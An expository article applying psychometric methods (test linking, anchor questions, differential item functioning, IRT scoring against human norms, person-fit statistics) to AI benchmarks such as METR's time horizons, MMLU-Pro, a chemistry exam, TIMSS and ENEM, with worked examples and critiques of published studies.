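The slope affects how fast progress seems to be. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 with the new tasks, so estimated growth is 1.26 times as fast. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new software seems to have mattered less. On the old tasks, it cut o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, it hardly changed the horizons of the three models that METR ran both ways.

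When Costa dropped each model in turn, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. But the two versions of GPT-4 are close to each other and far from the other models, so when one is dropped, the other keeps the slope from changing much. Leaving both out of the January figures lowers the slope from 1.26 to 1.03. The five newer models are consistent with a constant shift of about 23%, though five models are too few to rule out many alternatives.

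The choice of scale also affects how to interpret GPT-4's drop from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Both values fall within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, so the drop may reflect only a small change in estimated skill. On a scale of difficulty for AI models, the slope might be closer to 1.

This is a problem for METR's long-run trend, which combines old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new horizons for later models. The trend's doubling time is still 196 days, as it was before the revision, but METR did not convert the old horizons, and the two versions disagree most on weak models. Extending the January line would turn an old horizon of 1 minute into about 20 seconds, although that is well outside the range of the seven models. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to the set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's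 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so joining it to version 1.1 will require another link.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

Costa also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using the only six models in the audit that had scores on both. The slope depends heavily on how one expresses the scores:

| Scale for the scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
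|---|---|
| Logits | 0.976 |
| Probits (the normal-curve equivalent) | 1.043 |
| Percent correct | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of percent correct | 1.984 |

Percentages exaggerate the slope because the models are closer to the ceiling on the easier test. Going from 80% to 90% on the easier test is a gain of 0.81 logits, and so is going from 50% to 69% on the harder one. A link that is a pure shift in logits can therefore look like a slope of 1.9 in percentage points.

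The logit slope of 0.976 is close to the 1 that a constant shift would give, but its confidence interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa calculates that six models would have only a 6% chance of detecting a departure from 1 as small as the one observed, and an 80% chance only if the true slope were off by about 25%. METR's seven models have about the same power. Detecting a slope that is off by 10% would take about 23 shared models for MMLU and 31 for METR, if they were as noisy and as spread out as the present ones.

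Even a precise slope wouldn't make this equating, because MMLU-Pro has different questions that demand more reasoning, and up to ten answer options instead of four, which lowers the score expected from guessing. Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of linking assumptions. The regression also treats the old scores as exact, and Costa would prefer a method that allows for error in both sets of scores.

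### Choosing and testing anchors

With few anchors, the error in the link can be as large as the error in the skill estimates. Suppose 25 people and 100 models answer each anchor, and about half of each group get it right. The anchor's difficulty then has a standard error of 0.4 on the people's scale and 0.2 on the models' scale, so the difference between the two difficulties has a standard error of about 0.45. Averaging over four anchors reduces this to 0.22, and averaging over 20 reduces it to 0.10. Every linked score shares this error, so giving the models more questions that aren't anchors won't reduce it.

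Anchors should also span the range of difficulty. Doubling their spread improves the precision of a slope estimate as much as quadrupling their number. Habba and colleagues found that choosing the most discriminating questions as anchors gave much larger errors than choosing representative ones, because the most discriminating questions were bunched in a narrow region. They also found that results on the six benchmarks were unstable when the first calibration used 25 models and reliable when it used about 100.

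An anchor must keep the same wording, answer options, scoring and time limit. The 53 tasks that METR changed no longer qualify as anchors, at least until someone checks that the changes didn't affect the results.

An analyst can test for drift by comparing each anchor's difference between the scales with the median difference, then drop any anchors that are clearly out of line and link again. When the standard error is 0.45 logits, a shift of 2 logits is easy to detect but a shift of 0.5 isn't, so passing the test is weak evidence that an anchor is stable when few people answered. It helps to decide in advance how large a change in the result would matter. Vařejková and colleagues use half of a reported score point, which would be 0.05 logits for skills reported to one decimal place. If dropping the suspicious anchors changes the result by more than that, the analyst should report both results.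 Even if the anchors agree, they could all favor people or all favor models.

Anchors that leak together still agree with one another, so the best protection is to keep some private and check whether the public ones produce a different result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning tasks, all public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of task. If so, the 12-hour estimate reflects real ability, but it still depends heavily on five tasks.

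Models used as anchors should be ones that will still be available in a few years. Costa recommends rerunning a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, on every new version of a benchmark. None of the 35 open-weight models in the audit had a METR time horizon.

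## Testing whether a question is equally hard for people and models of equal skill

Linking people's and models' scales requires anchor questions that are equally hard for people and models of equal skill. A question that doesn't meet this requirement has differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (2003), from ETS, which runs the GRE and the TOEFL, defines DIF as people in different groups performing differently on a question despite having about equal knowledge and skill.

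Psychometricians call a difference in scores between groups "impact", as distinct from DIF. If 90% of models and 60% of students solve a physics problem, the models may simply be better at physics. The problem shows DIF only if a model and a student of equal skill have different chances of solving it. A problem can also show DIF when both groups score the same. If the models are better at physics in general but do no better than the students on this problem, the problem is harder for them than for equally skilled students.

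DIF is uniform when the gap in log odds between people and models is the same at every level of skill. In the Rasch model, this means the question has one difficulty for people and another for models. DIF is non-uniform when the gap changes with skill, for example when the question's discrimination differs between the groups. Suppose a question has difficulty b = 0 for both groups, but discrimination a = 1 for people and a = 2 for models. At a skill of 1, people get it right 73% of the time and models 88%. At a skill of −1, people get it right 27% of the time and models 12%. The question therefore favors models at high skill and people at low skill.

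*Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI tests designed for people, treats the absence of such differences as a necessary condition for any valid comparison between people and language models. A common cause of DIF is a second skill, such as reading diagrams, in which the groups differ. (The groups can also be two developers' models on a safety benchmark.)

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel devised this procedure in 1959 for medical research, and Holland and Thayer adapted it to test questions in the 1980s. It doesn't require a response model. The analyst sorts test takers into strata by their score on the test, compares people with models inside each stratum, and combines the results into a common odds ratio:

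α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each stratum, A people got the question right and B got it wrong, C models got it right and D got it wrong, and N is the total. An α of 1 means no DIF, and an α below 1 means the question favors models. Here is an example with two strata:

| Stratum | People, right/wrong | Models, right/wrong | People's success | Models' success | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
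| Low scores | 30/70 | 5/5 | 30% | 50% | 1.36 | 3.18 |
| High scores | 70/30 | 16/4 | 70% | 80% | 2.33 | 4.00 |

The common odds ratio is 3.70/7.18 = 0.51, so people's odds of answering correctly are about half those of models with similar scores. Its logarithm is −0.66, so the question is about 0.66 logits easier for models. If the strata are ignored, people get 50% right and models 70%, which gives an odds ratio of 0.43. This exaggerates the DIF because two-thirds of the models are in the high stratum, compared with half of the people.

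An odds ratio of 0.51 shows a large or a moderate advantage for models, depending on the limits used. ETS multiplies the logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 and ignores the sign. According to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026), analysts usually call a result below 1 negligible, from 1 to 1.5 moderate, and anything higher large. These limits correspond to factors of 1.53 and 1.89 in the odds. The example comes to 1.56, just inside the large band. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) uses rounder limits, factors of 1.5 and 2, which put the example in the moderate band.

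With only 30 models, the test may fail to detect a difference. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square statistic is 1.6 (p = 0.20), and the 95% range for the models' odds runs from about 0.8 to 4.7 times the people's. Most analysts flag a question only if the result is both statistically significant and at least moderate in size, so they wouldn't flag this one. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that ETS's rule for its most serious category often misses DIF even in large samples.

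The test also averages over the strata, so it can miss non-uniform DIF that favors models in one stratum and people in another.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression handles both kinds of DIF. For each question, the analyst fits

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

where S is the test taker's score and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. The first fit uses only the score. The second adds β₂, which measures uniform DIF, and the third adds β₃, which lets the gap change with the score. If adding β₂ improves the fit significantly, the question shows uniform DIF. If adding β₃ improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

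For uniform DIF, multiplying β₂ by 2.35 puts it on the ETS scale, where the same limits apply. The other common effect size is the increase in R², a measure of how well the score and group together account for the answers, but its limits are disputed. Analysts have long used 0.035 and 0.07 for Nagelkerke's version of R². Cichrová and colleagues simulated 1,008 kinds of data set, 1,000 times each, and found that these limits put only 27% of questions with uniform DIF in the right category. They propose 0.010 and 0.021 for uniform DIF, which raises the share to 63%, and 0.002 and 0.008 for non-uniform DIF. In a survey of 180,553 adolescents, the age difference in reports of sleeping difficulties counted as negligible, moderate or large under the old limits, depending on which effect size was used.

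Both methods need many more answers than a typical human baseline provides. When about half of each group gets a question right, the difference between its difficulty for people and its difficulty for models has a standard error of roughly √(4/people + 4/models). With 25 people and 20 models per question, as in HumanVQA, the standard error is 0.6 logits. A test would then have an 80% chance of detecting DIF only if it were at least about 1.7 logits, and the moderate band starts at 0.43. With 100 models, the chance of detecting a shift of 0.43 logits is at most about 57%, however many people answer.

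Both tests also depend on the matching score. If many questions show DIF, a person and a model with the same score may not have the same skill. Analysts usually match on the total score, including the question under test, though some leave that question out. They may also refine the score by removing flagged questions and rerunning the tests until the set of flagged questions stops changing. Zwick reports that this refinement helps when most of the DIF favors one group and can hurt when the DIF is balanced, and recommends it when nobody knows which applies. The final set can still be wrong because each round relies on the questions the previous round kept.

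### Students and chatbots on two exams

Zeinfeld and colleagues, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, believe they are the first to use DIF tests on chatbots' answers. They had answers from 931 students to a 22-question high school chemistry test, and from more than 4,800 people to the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam. Both tests were multiple choice and included figures and formulas.

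The chatbots were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since overtaken by newer models. Each received the whole test as a PDF in 20 separate sessions, which gave 120 rows of answers. Skipped questions counted as wrong for both chatbots and students. The researchers removed people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range and sampled the data down to one chatbot row for every ten people. For each question, they matched people and chatbots by their score on the other questions, using up to four strata for the Mantel-Haenszel method.

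Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 exam questions. Logistic regression flagged ten on each test. Mantel-Haenszel also flagged all 20 of those, but in the opposite direction every time. The researchers published success rates for the chemistry test, so it is possible to check which method is right there:

| Chemistry question | Students' success | Chatbots' success | Easier for, by logistic regression | Easier for, by Mantel-Haenszel |
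|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | Students | Chatbots |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students | Chatbots |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Students | Chatbots |
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots | Students |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Students | Chatbots |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students | Chatbots |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots | Students |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots | Students |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots | Students |
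| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | Students | Chatbots |

The raw success rates match the logistic regression on all ten questions. They contradict Mantel-Haenszel on these ten and on the other seven that it flagged. Matching on skill probably doesn't explain the contradiction. It can reverse a raw difference, and Zeinfeld and colleagues offer questions 6 and 7 as examples, but the two groups had similar averages on the whole test (71% for students and 76% for chatbots), so matching should rarely reverse gaps this large. Random noise isn't a plausible explanation either, since 20 random directions would all come out opposite only about once in a million times. Most likely, the direction labels got swapped somewhere in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis. If so, the list of flagged questions may still be correct, but each question favors the opposite group from the one the paper reports.

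The researchers attribute the disagreement to noise in Mantel-Haenszel, based on a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people, 50 times for each exam, and counted how often each method still flagged a question. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many questions once or twice and a few up to five times. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, and most of its false alarms on the chemistry test came from questions 5, 9 and 10. Students' answers to these three questions hardly correlated with their scores on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression, but only for questions where this correlation is at least 0.20, which excludes question 5.

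In the placebo test, though, Mantel-Haenszel's false alarm rate was below the 5% that the significance level allows. It was about 3.4% on the entrance exam and 2.5% on the chemistry test, where logistic regression's rate was around 3%. The placebo test couldn't have caught swapped labels, because random groups of people have no true difference whose direction could be reported wrongly.

The logistic regression list probably leaves out some real differences. Zeinfeld and colleagues required an increase in R² of 0.035, the old limit that Cichrová and colleagues want to replace. That limit was also meant for Nagelkerke's R², but Zeinfeld's team used McFadden's, which is usually smaller. Question 3 isn't on the list, although 60% of students and 92% of chatbots got it right. Neither method flagged question 20, which every chatbot but only 55% of students got right, probably because a group that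 never fails has infinite odds, which neither method handles well.

### What the experts made of the flagged questions

Two chemistry experts read the questions that logistic regression had flagged and discussed eight of them in detail. Four of the eight favored chatbots, and these require applying a rule or definition consistently. Question 12 can mislead students who think table salt consists of atoms, but the chatbots avoided this mistake. In question 16, they tracked a solution's concentration through several steps. Question 17 is about conservation of matter, and question 19 is about oxidation states.

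The four questions that favored students were more varied. Questions 6 and 7 show diagrams of particles in solution that follow unstated conventions, such as leaving out the water molecules. Questions 14 and 15 depend on the exact wording. For example, the remark in question 15 that volumes were measured under the same conditions implies that gas volumes are proportional to the number of molecules. Question 14 also needs a long calculation in which an early mistake makes the rest wrong.

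This account is plausible, but it is weak evidence of why the questions differ. The experts knew which group each question favored, and they didn't look at unflagged questions, some of which may have similar diagrams or wording. The account would be more convincing if experts could pick out the flagged questions from a mixed set, or predict which group each question favored without being told. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF between groups of students from the text of 42,180 school test questions. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups. Many of the words linked to DIF belonged to topics the tests were meant to cover, which may be why expert reviews of flagged questions are often inconclusive.

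### Six chatbots or 120?

Zeinfeld and colleagues call the 20 runs of each chatbot "artificial students", and their tests treat all 120 rows as independent. Real students differ from one another much more than runs of one chatbot do. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) lists too little variation as one of two main reasons language models are poor stand-ins for human test takers.

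In the earlier two-stratum example, entering each of the 30 models 20 times with the same answers barely changes the common odds ratio, from 0.51 to 0.50. But it raises the DIF test's chi-square statistic from 1.6 to 14.4 and lowers the p-value from 0.20 to below 0.001. The chatbots' runs weren't exact copies, so the effect in the Weizmann data is probably smaller, but the p-values are still much too low as evidence about chatbots in general. The placebo test couldn't reveal this problem because its 60 stand-ins were 60 different people.

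Six chatbots may be enough to detect a difference on the most extreme questions. If each chatbot had the students' 48% chance of getting question 17 right, six independent chatbots would all get it right only about 1% of the time. However, with 22 questions, a result this unlikely has more chances to occur on at least one of them. A better analysis would give each chatbot one row, or calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole chatbots instead of single runs.

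Pooling old and new chatbots is also a problem because their scores had two peaks, one for each generation. The low strata therefore contained mostly old chatbots and the high strata mostly new ones. A question with a diagram that only the new ones could read would then seem to show non-uniform DIF between chatbots and people. Half of the 20 logistic regression flags were for non-uniform DIF, and some of these may really be due to differences between chatbot generations.

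The researchers acknowledge that the chatbots may also have seen some of the questions during training. Those questions would look unusually easy for them and would raise their matching scores, so the remaining questions would look harder for chatbots than for students of supposedly equal skill. Prior exposure could therefore produce flags in both directions. DIF tests can't distinguish exposure from real strength, but retesting with new versions of the flagged questions, with different numbers and wording, could. *Differential Item Functioning* describes a model for cases where nobody knows which questions leaked or who saw them. It sorts both test takers and questions into hidden classes to look for signs of prior knowledge.

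### Why the size of the gap depends on an assumption

Suppose every question on a test is one logit easier for models than for people. The models' answers will look exactly as they would if the models were one logit more skilled and the questions were equally hard for both groups. The Rasch formula depends only on skill minus difficulty (θ − b), so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

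*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in the 2PL with uniform DIF, adding any number c to one group's average skill and making every question harder for that group by c doesn't change any predicted answer. With at least three questions and large groups, this shift is the only thing the data can't determine. We can still estimate how much the difficulty gap between the groups differs from one question to another.

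The chemistry test shows how much the shift matters. Treat all the students as one test taker and all the chatbots as another, and take the difference between their log odds on each question. On question 17 the chatbots are ahead by 3.9 logits, and on question 15 they are behind by 1.8. So relative to question 15, question 17 is about 5.7 logits easier for chatbots than for students, whatever one assumes about skill. The gap in skill itself depends on which questions one believes are equally hard for both:

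| Questions assumed to be equally hard for both | Chatbots' lead over students, in logits |
|---|---|
| 12, 16, 17 and 19 | 2.5 |
| The median question | 1.1 |
| All 22, in one Rasch fit | 0.3 |
| 6, 7, 14 and 15 | −2.2 |

These figures are rough, but even with a better statistical model, the result would depend on which questions we assume are fair. The chatbots come out far ahead if we trust the rule-based questions, but behind if we trust the diagram and wording questions.

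Methods that don't need anchors instead make an assumption about the overall pattern of DIF. Chen and colleagues choose the shift that minimizes the total size of the DIF effects. In the Rasch model, this amounts to treating the median question as fair, and it gives the right answer whenever more than half of the questions are equally hard for both groups. That condition is reasonable for two groups of students taking an exam that professionals wrote for them, but it looks doubtful here. If most questions were fair, most of the gaps would cluster around one value. The gaps on the 22 chemistry questions run from −2.7 logits upward, and only four are within half a logit of the median.

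Matching on test scores also assumes that the test as a whole favors neither group. If a student and a chatbot have the same total and the chatbot did better on some questions, it must have done worse on others. The numbers of questions flagged in each direction therefore tend to balance, even if every question is easier for chatbots than for equally skilled students. Mantel-Haenszel flagged eight chemistry questions in one direction and nine in the other, and on the entrance exam the split was 15 to 14. These near-even splits don't show whether the test as a whole favors one group.

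The analyst therefore has to justify an anchor with reasons that don't depend on the answers. For instance, the analyst might use newly written plain-text questions that need no diagrams, and explain why they should be equally hard for people and models of equal skill. Others can dispute that argument, so it helps to show how the gap between people and models changes with another plausible set of anchors.

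### How common DIF can be

No published study measures how often DIF occurs between people and a wide range of models, but a study that compares models with themselves across languages suggests that it could be very common. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems from MGSM in 11 languages. They tested whether each problem became harder or easier in translation than the language's general difficulty would explain. Their anchors were the 63 problems whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages.

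Averaged across languages, 48.3% of the other 187 problems showed significant DIF relative to English, ranging from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. The difficulties shifted by 1.14 logits on average, but part of that shift is estimation error. On MMLU, the average share was 31.8%, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili.

Dhar and colleagues flagged 48.3% of questions, using a correction that keeps the expected share of flags that are false to 5%, so most of the flags should reflect real departures from the model. By contrast, when a statistical test flags around 5% of questions, many of the flags may be false, as *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* points out about the ACT admissions test's Mantel-Haenszel checks.

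Those departures may not all be DIF, because the analysis used the Rasch model even though the 2PL fitted all of these data sets better. Suppose the models are two units less skilled in Swahili than in English. Their log odds fall by 4 on a question with a = 2, and by 1 on a question with a = 0.5. In a Rasch analysis, the first question would seem harder in Swahili than in English and the second easier, even if neither shows DIF. The same error can arise between people and models when one group is much more skilled than the other.

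The 48.3% also excludes the anchors, which the researchers chose for their stability. If the anchors are counted as unflagged, the figure is 36% of all 250 problems. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with translation. Even so, this DIF appeared when the models stayed the same and only the language changed. People and models differ in many more ways, so DIF between them is unlikely to be rare.

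### What to do with flagged questions

An analyst can drop the flagged questions, free them (give each a separate difficulty for people and for models), or report them separately. Suppose 100 questions have a difficulty of 0 for people. Eighty are equally hard for models, and the other 20 are 2 logits harder for models. If the people have a skill of 0 and the models have a skill of 0.5, the people get 50% right. The models get 62% of the first 80 questions right and 18% of the other 20, which is 53% overall.

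| Treatment of the 20 flagged questions | Models' lead over people, in logits |
|---|---|
| Keep them and assume equal difficulty | 0.14 |
| Drop them | 0.50 |
| Free them | 0.50 |
| Report them separately | 0.50 on the 80, −1.50 on the 20 |

Dropping a question and freeing its difficulty give the same gap between people and models, because a question with a separate difficulty in each group carries no information about that gap. Freeing still uses the answers to compare people with people and models with models, which in this example lowers the standard error of a single model's skill from 0.23 to 0.21. But it needs enough answers from each group to estimate two difficulties, which a small human baseline may not provide.

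Whether 0.50 or 0.14 is the better answer depends on why the 20 questions are harder for models. If the PDF garbled their diagrams, the questions measure little of a model's skill in chemistry, and the analyst should drop them or rerun them with clean images. If chemists have to read such diagrams, dropping the questions hides a real weakness and exaggerates the models' skill. Cichrová and colleagues likewise say it may be reasonable to keep a question if the second skill is part of what the test is meant to measure.

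Dropping questions also makes the result look more certain than it is, because analysts use the same answers to choose the questions and to estimate the gap. According to *Differential Item Functioning*, ordinary confidence intervals are usually wrong after such a selection. One remedy is to resample the test takers many times and repeat the whole procedure, including the flagging, each time. Fixing the flagging rule in advance also prevents anyone from choosing the rule that gives the gap they prefer.

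Separate reporting is usually the best choice for comparing people with models, because the other two options hide how much the gap varies with the type of question. On the chemistry test as a whole, the chatbots scored 76% and the students 71%. On the four flagged questions about rules and definitions, the chatbots averaged 89% and the students 46%. On the four that depend on diagrams or exact wording, the chatbots averaged 49% and the students 87%.

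## Scoring models on a scale calibrated on people

For many exams, examiners have already estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of people. An analyst can hold those difficulties fixed, along with each question's discrimination and guessing floor, give the same questions to an AI model, and find the skill θ that best explains its answers. Only θ is unknown, so the method works for a single model, and scoring another model later won't change the first result.

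The last step is to find the model's place among people. If human skill follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's percentile is

100 × Φ((θ − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. On a scale with μ = 0 and σ = 1, a skill of 1.0 is at the 84th percentile. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.3, its 95% range runs from the 66th percentile to the 94th.

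Scoring a model on a scale calibrated on people assumes that each question is as hard for the model as for a person of equal skill. Person-fit statistics can partly check this assumption from a single model's answers, but differential item functioning (DIF) tests can't, because they compare groups.

### Eighth-grade mathematics

Fang and colleagues used this procedure in their PATCH study to score four models on 88 mathematics questions from TIMSS 2011. In each of 56 regions, TIMSS had tested about 4,000 eighth-graders from about 150 schools, enough to keep the standard error of a region's average at or below 0.035 standard deviations.

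The questions came with official parameters. Fang and colleagues used the 3PL for the 48 multiple-choice questions and the 2PL for 30 open questions marked right or wrong. Ten other questions allowed half marks, which need an extension of the 2PL that gives a probability for each possible mark. The models were GPT-4V, Gemini-Pro-Vision, Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max, all long since overtaken. Each model was tested with 11 versions of the prompt that differed only in details such as a heading in capitals. The researchers marked the answers by hand with the official guide, estimated each model's θ for each version, and averaged the 11 estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

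GPT-4V ranked first on both percent correct and the skill scale. Its lead over the average of the best region, South Korea, was statistically significant by percent correct (p < 0.01) but not on the skill scale (p = 0.24), where the 95% intervals overlapped. The rest of the ranking changed only moderately. Gemini-Pro-Vision and Qwen-VL-Max overtook Russia, Hungary fell five places, and Qwen-VL-Plus climbed nine. Fang and colleagues expect bigger changes on benchmarks whose questions are less carefully chosen than those of TIMSS.

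They conclude that percent correct suggests superhuman performance and that IRT rules it out. Neither claim is convincing. Beating South Korea's average isn't superhuman, because about half of South Korea's students do it too. The p-value of 0.24 means these data aren't enough to tell whether GPT-4V and the average South Korean student differ, which doesn't show that they are equally good.

The uncertainty estimates are probably also too small on both scales. The statistical tests have about 10 degrees of freedom, which suggests they measure GPT-4V's uncertainty by the spread across the 11 prompts. That spread shows how sensitive the model is to prompt wording, but not how it would do on other questions. A model that gets 80% of 88 questions right has a standard error of about 4 percentage points from the choice of questions alone.

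The design is more useful today than the scores. It uses a well-defined human population, applies the same marking guide to people and models, and measures human performance very precisely. But few tests allow this design. Fang and colleagues know of only two academic tests, TIMSS and its reading counterpart PIRLS, that outsiders can readily use without the owner's help. Public questions may also be in a model's training data. When the researchers asked the models about the questions by their official ID numbers, none could identify them, but a model can be trained on a question without being able to identify it by number. A newer model might also answer all 88 questions correctly, which would give only a lower limit on its skill.

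### When only averages are public

In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) took 489 multiple-choice questions from NAEP, the US national assessment of school students. They calculated each question's difficulty as ln((1 − p)/p), using only the share p of students who got it right. They then estimated the ability θ of 11 models and converted each θ into a percentile, assuming that student ability has a standard deviation of 1. The strong general-purpose models scored above the average student in every grade, in some cases at the 95th to 99th percentile.

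Published averages are enough to set the zero of the scale, but they don't show how widely students differ. Suppose a model gets 90% right on questions that half of students get right, which puts it 2.2 logits above the average student. The averages fit equally well whether student skill has a standard deviation of 1 logit, which would put the model at the 99th percentile, or 1.5 logits, which would put it at the 93rd.

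### Brazil's university entrance exam

The ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam, has 45 questions in each of four subject areas, and the authority that runs it publishes official 3PL parameters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto used these parameters to score ten models on the 2022 and 2023 exams. They followed the authority's method, a Bayesian estimate with a standard normal prior. The table shows seven of the models. The last column, calculated from their results, averages the estimates for the separate subject areas.

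| Model | Percent correct | Skill, all questions pooled | Skill, average of four subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4 | 2.74 | 2.52 |
| o4-mini | 84.4 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4 | 1.27 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1 | 1.70 | 1.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.5 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The human candidates averaged 39.8%, and o3 was in their top 1%. In the pooled estimates, DeepSeek R1 is well below DeepSeek V3 despite answering more questions correctly, and GPT-4o is level with o4-mini despite scoring nearly ten points lower.

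The guessing floor may explain part of this. In the 3PL, a right answer to a hard question counts for less when the test taker's other answers suggest a lucky guess. With a floor of 0.20 and equal discriminations, a right answer has a weight of 0.40 if the question is 2 logits above the test taker's skill and 0.97 if it is 2 logits below. R1 did much better than V3 in mathematics, the hardest area for people, and worse in languages and natural sciences. The exam authority scores each subject area separately, so no candidate receives a pooled score. Averaging the four area estimates puts R1, GPT-4o and V3 back in the order of their percent correct.

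The mathematics results are stranger, because the models' estimated skills rank them in the reverse order of their raw scores. Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick got 12, 13 and 14 of the 44 questions right (27%, 30% and 32%), but their estimated skills, when mathematics is scored separately, are 0.92, −0.30 and −0.52. This puts Scout 1.4 units ahead of Maverick. A skill of 0.92 would be at about the 82nd percentile of a standard normal population, although Scout got fewer questions right than the average candidate, who got 34%.

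*Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) reports that people's ENEM scores mostly follow their share of right answers. Scout may have solved some hard questions and missed many easy ones, or there may be a mistake in the analysis. Taschetto and Fileto give no standard errors and leave plots of model fit to future work, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

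### Do models find the same questions hard?

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 open-weight models with people on 549 NAEP questions in reading, history and economics, and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. They averaged the probability each model gave the right option over four orderings of the options, and adjusted the models' overall confidence to match human answers as closely as possible.

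If the same questions are hard for models and people, these probabilities should be lower on questions that fewer people get right. The correlations were highest on the Cambridge questions for the lowest level, at 0.32 to 0.56. Most others were weaker, and on some fourth-grade history questions they were significantly negative. When the researchers instead used NAEP's official curves to predict how an average student would do on each question, the predictions correlated almost perfectly with real students' results.

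Säuberli and colleagues found that the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Noise wouldn't make different models agree, so this is evidence against one explanation of a weak correlation, that a model knows nearly all the answers and its remaining differences in confidence are noise. The larger models also rarely favored the wrong options that tempt students.

Agreement between difficulties estimated from models' answers and from people's answers varies a lot between tests. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. The typical error was still 1.9 logits, on questions whose difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. A high correlation shows that the order of difficulty is similar, but scoring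 models with fixed human parameters also requires the distances between questions to be right.

Models are not very good at estimating how hard people find questions. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to estimate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions. The best model's estimates had a moderate rank correlation with the official values, but the models systematically underestimated difficulty and did worse on questions with images. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that being good at solving the questions often made a model worse at estimating their difficulty for students. These results are a reason not to replace a human calibration with a model's estimates, though they don't show which questions are hard for the models themselves.

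### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how surprising one test taker's pattern of answers is, given the difficulty of the questions. The simplest one counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of questions where the test taker missed the easier one and got the harder one right. Someone who gets five of ten questions right has no Guttman errors if those are the five easiest, and 25, the maximum, if they are the five hardest. Dividing the count by the maximum gives G*, which ranges from 0 to 1.

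Other statistics use the fitted curves. The log-likelihood of a pattern is

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the expected chance of success. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z, which is strongly negative for surprising patterns. The outfit statistic takes each squared difference x − P, divides it by P(1 − P), and averages the results. Its expected value is 1. A single lucky guess on a very hard question can raise outfit a lot, as *TopicResponse* (2016) explains, so analysts also use infit, which gives more weight to questions near the test taker's level.

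The next table shows four test takers who each answer 20 questions at b = −2 and 20 at b = 2. Each gets 20 of the 40 right, so the Rasch model gives them all a skill of 0.

| Easy questions right, of 20 | Hard questions right, of 20 | Estimated skill | l_z | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | −2.6 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −7.4 | 3.76 |

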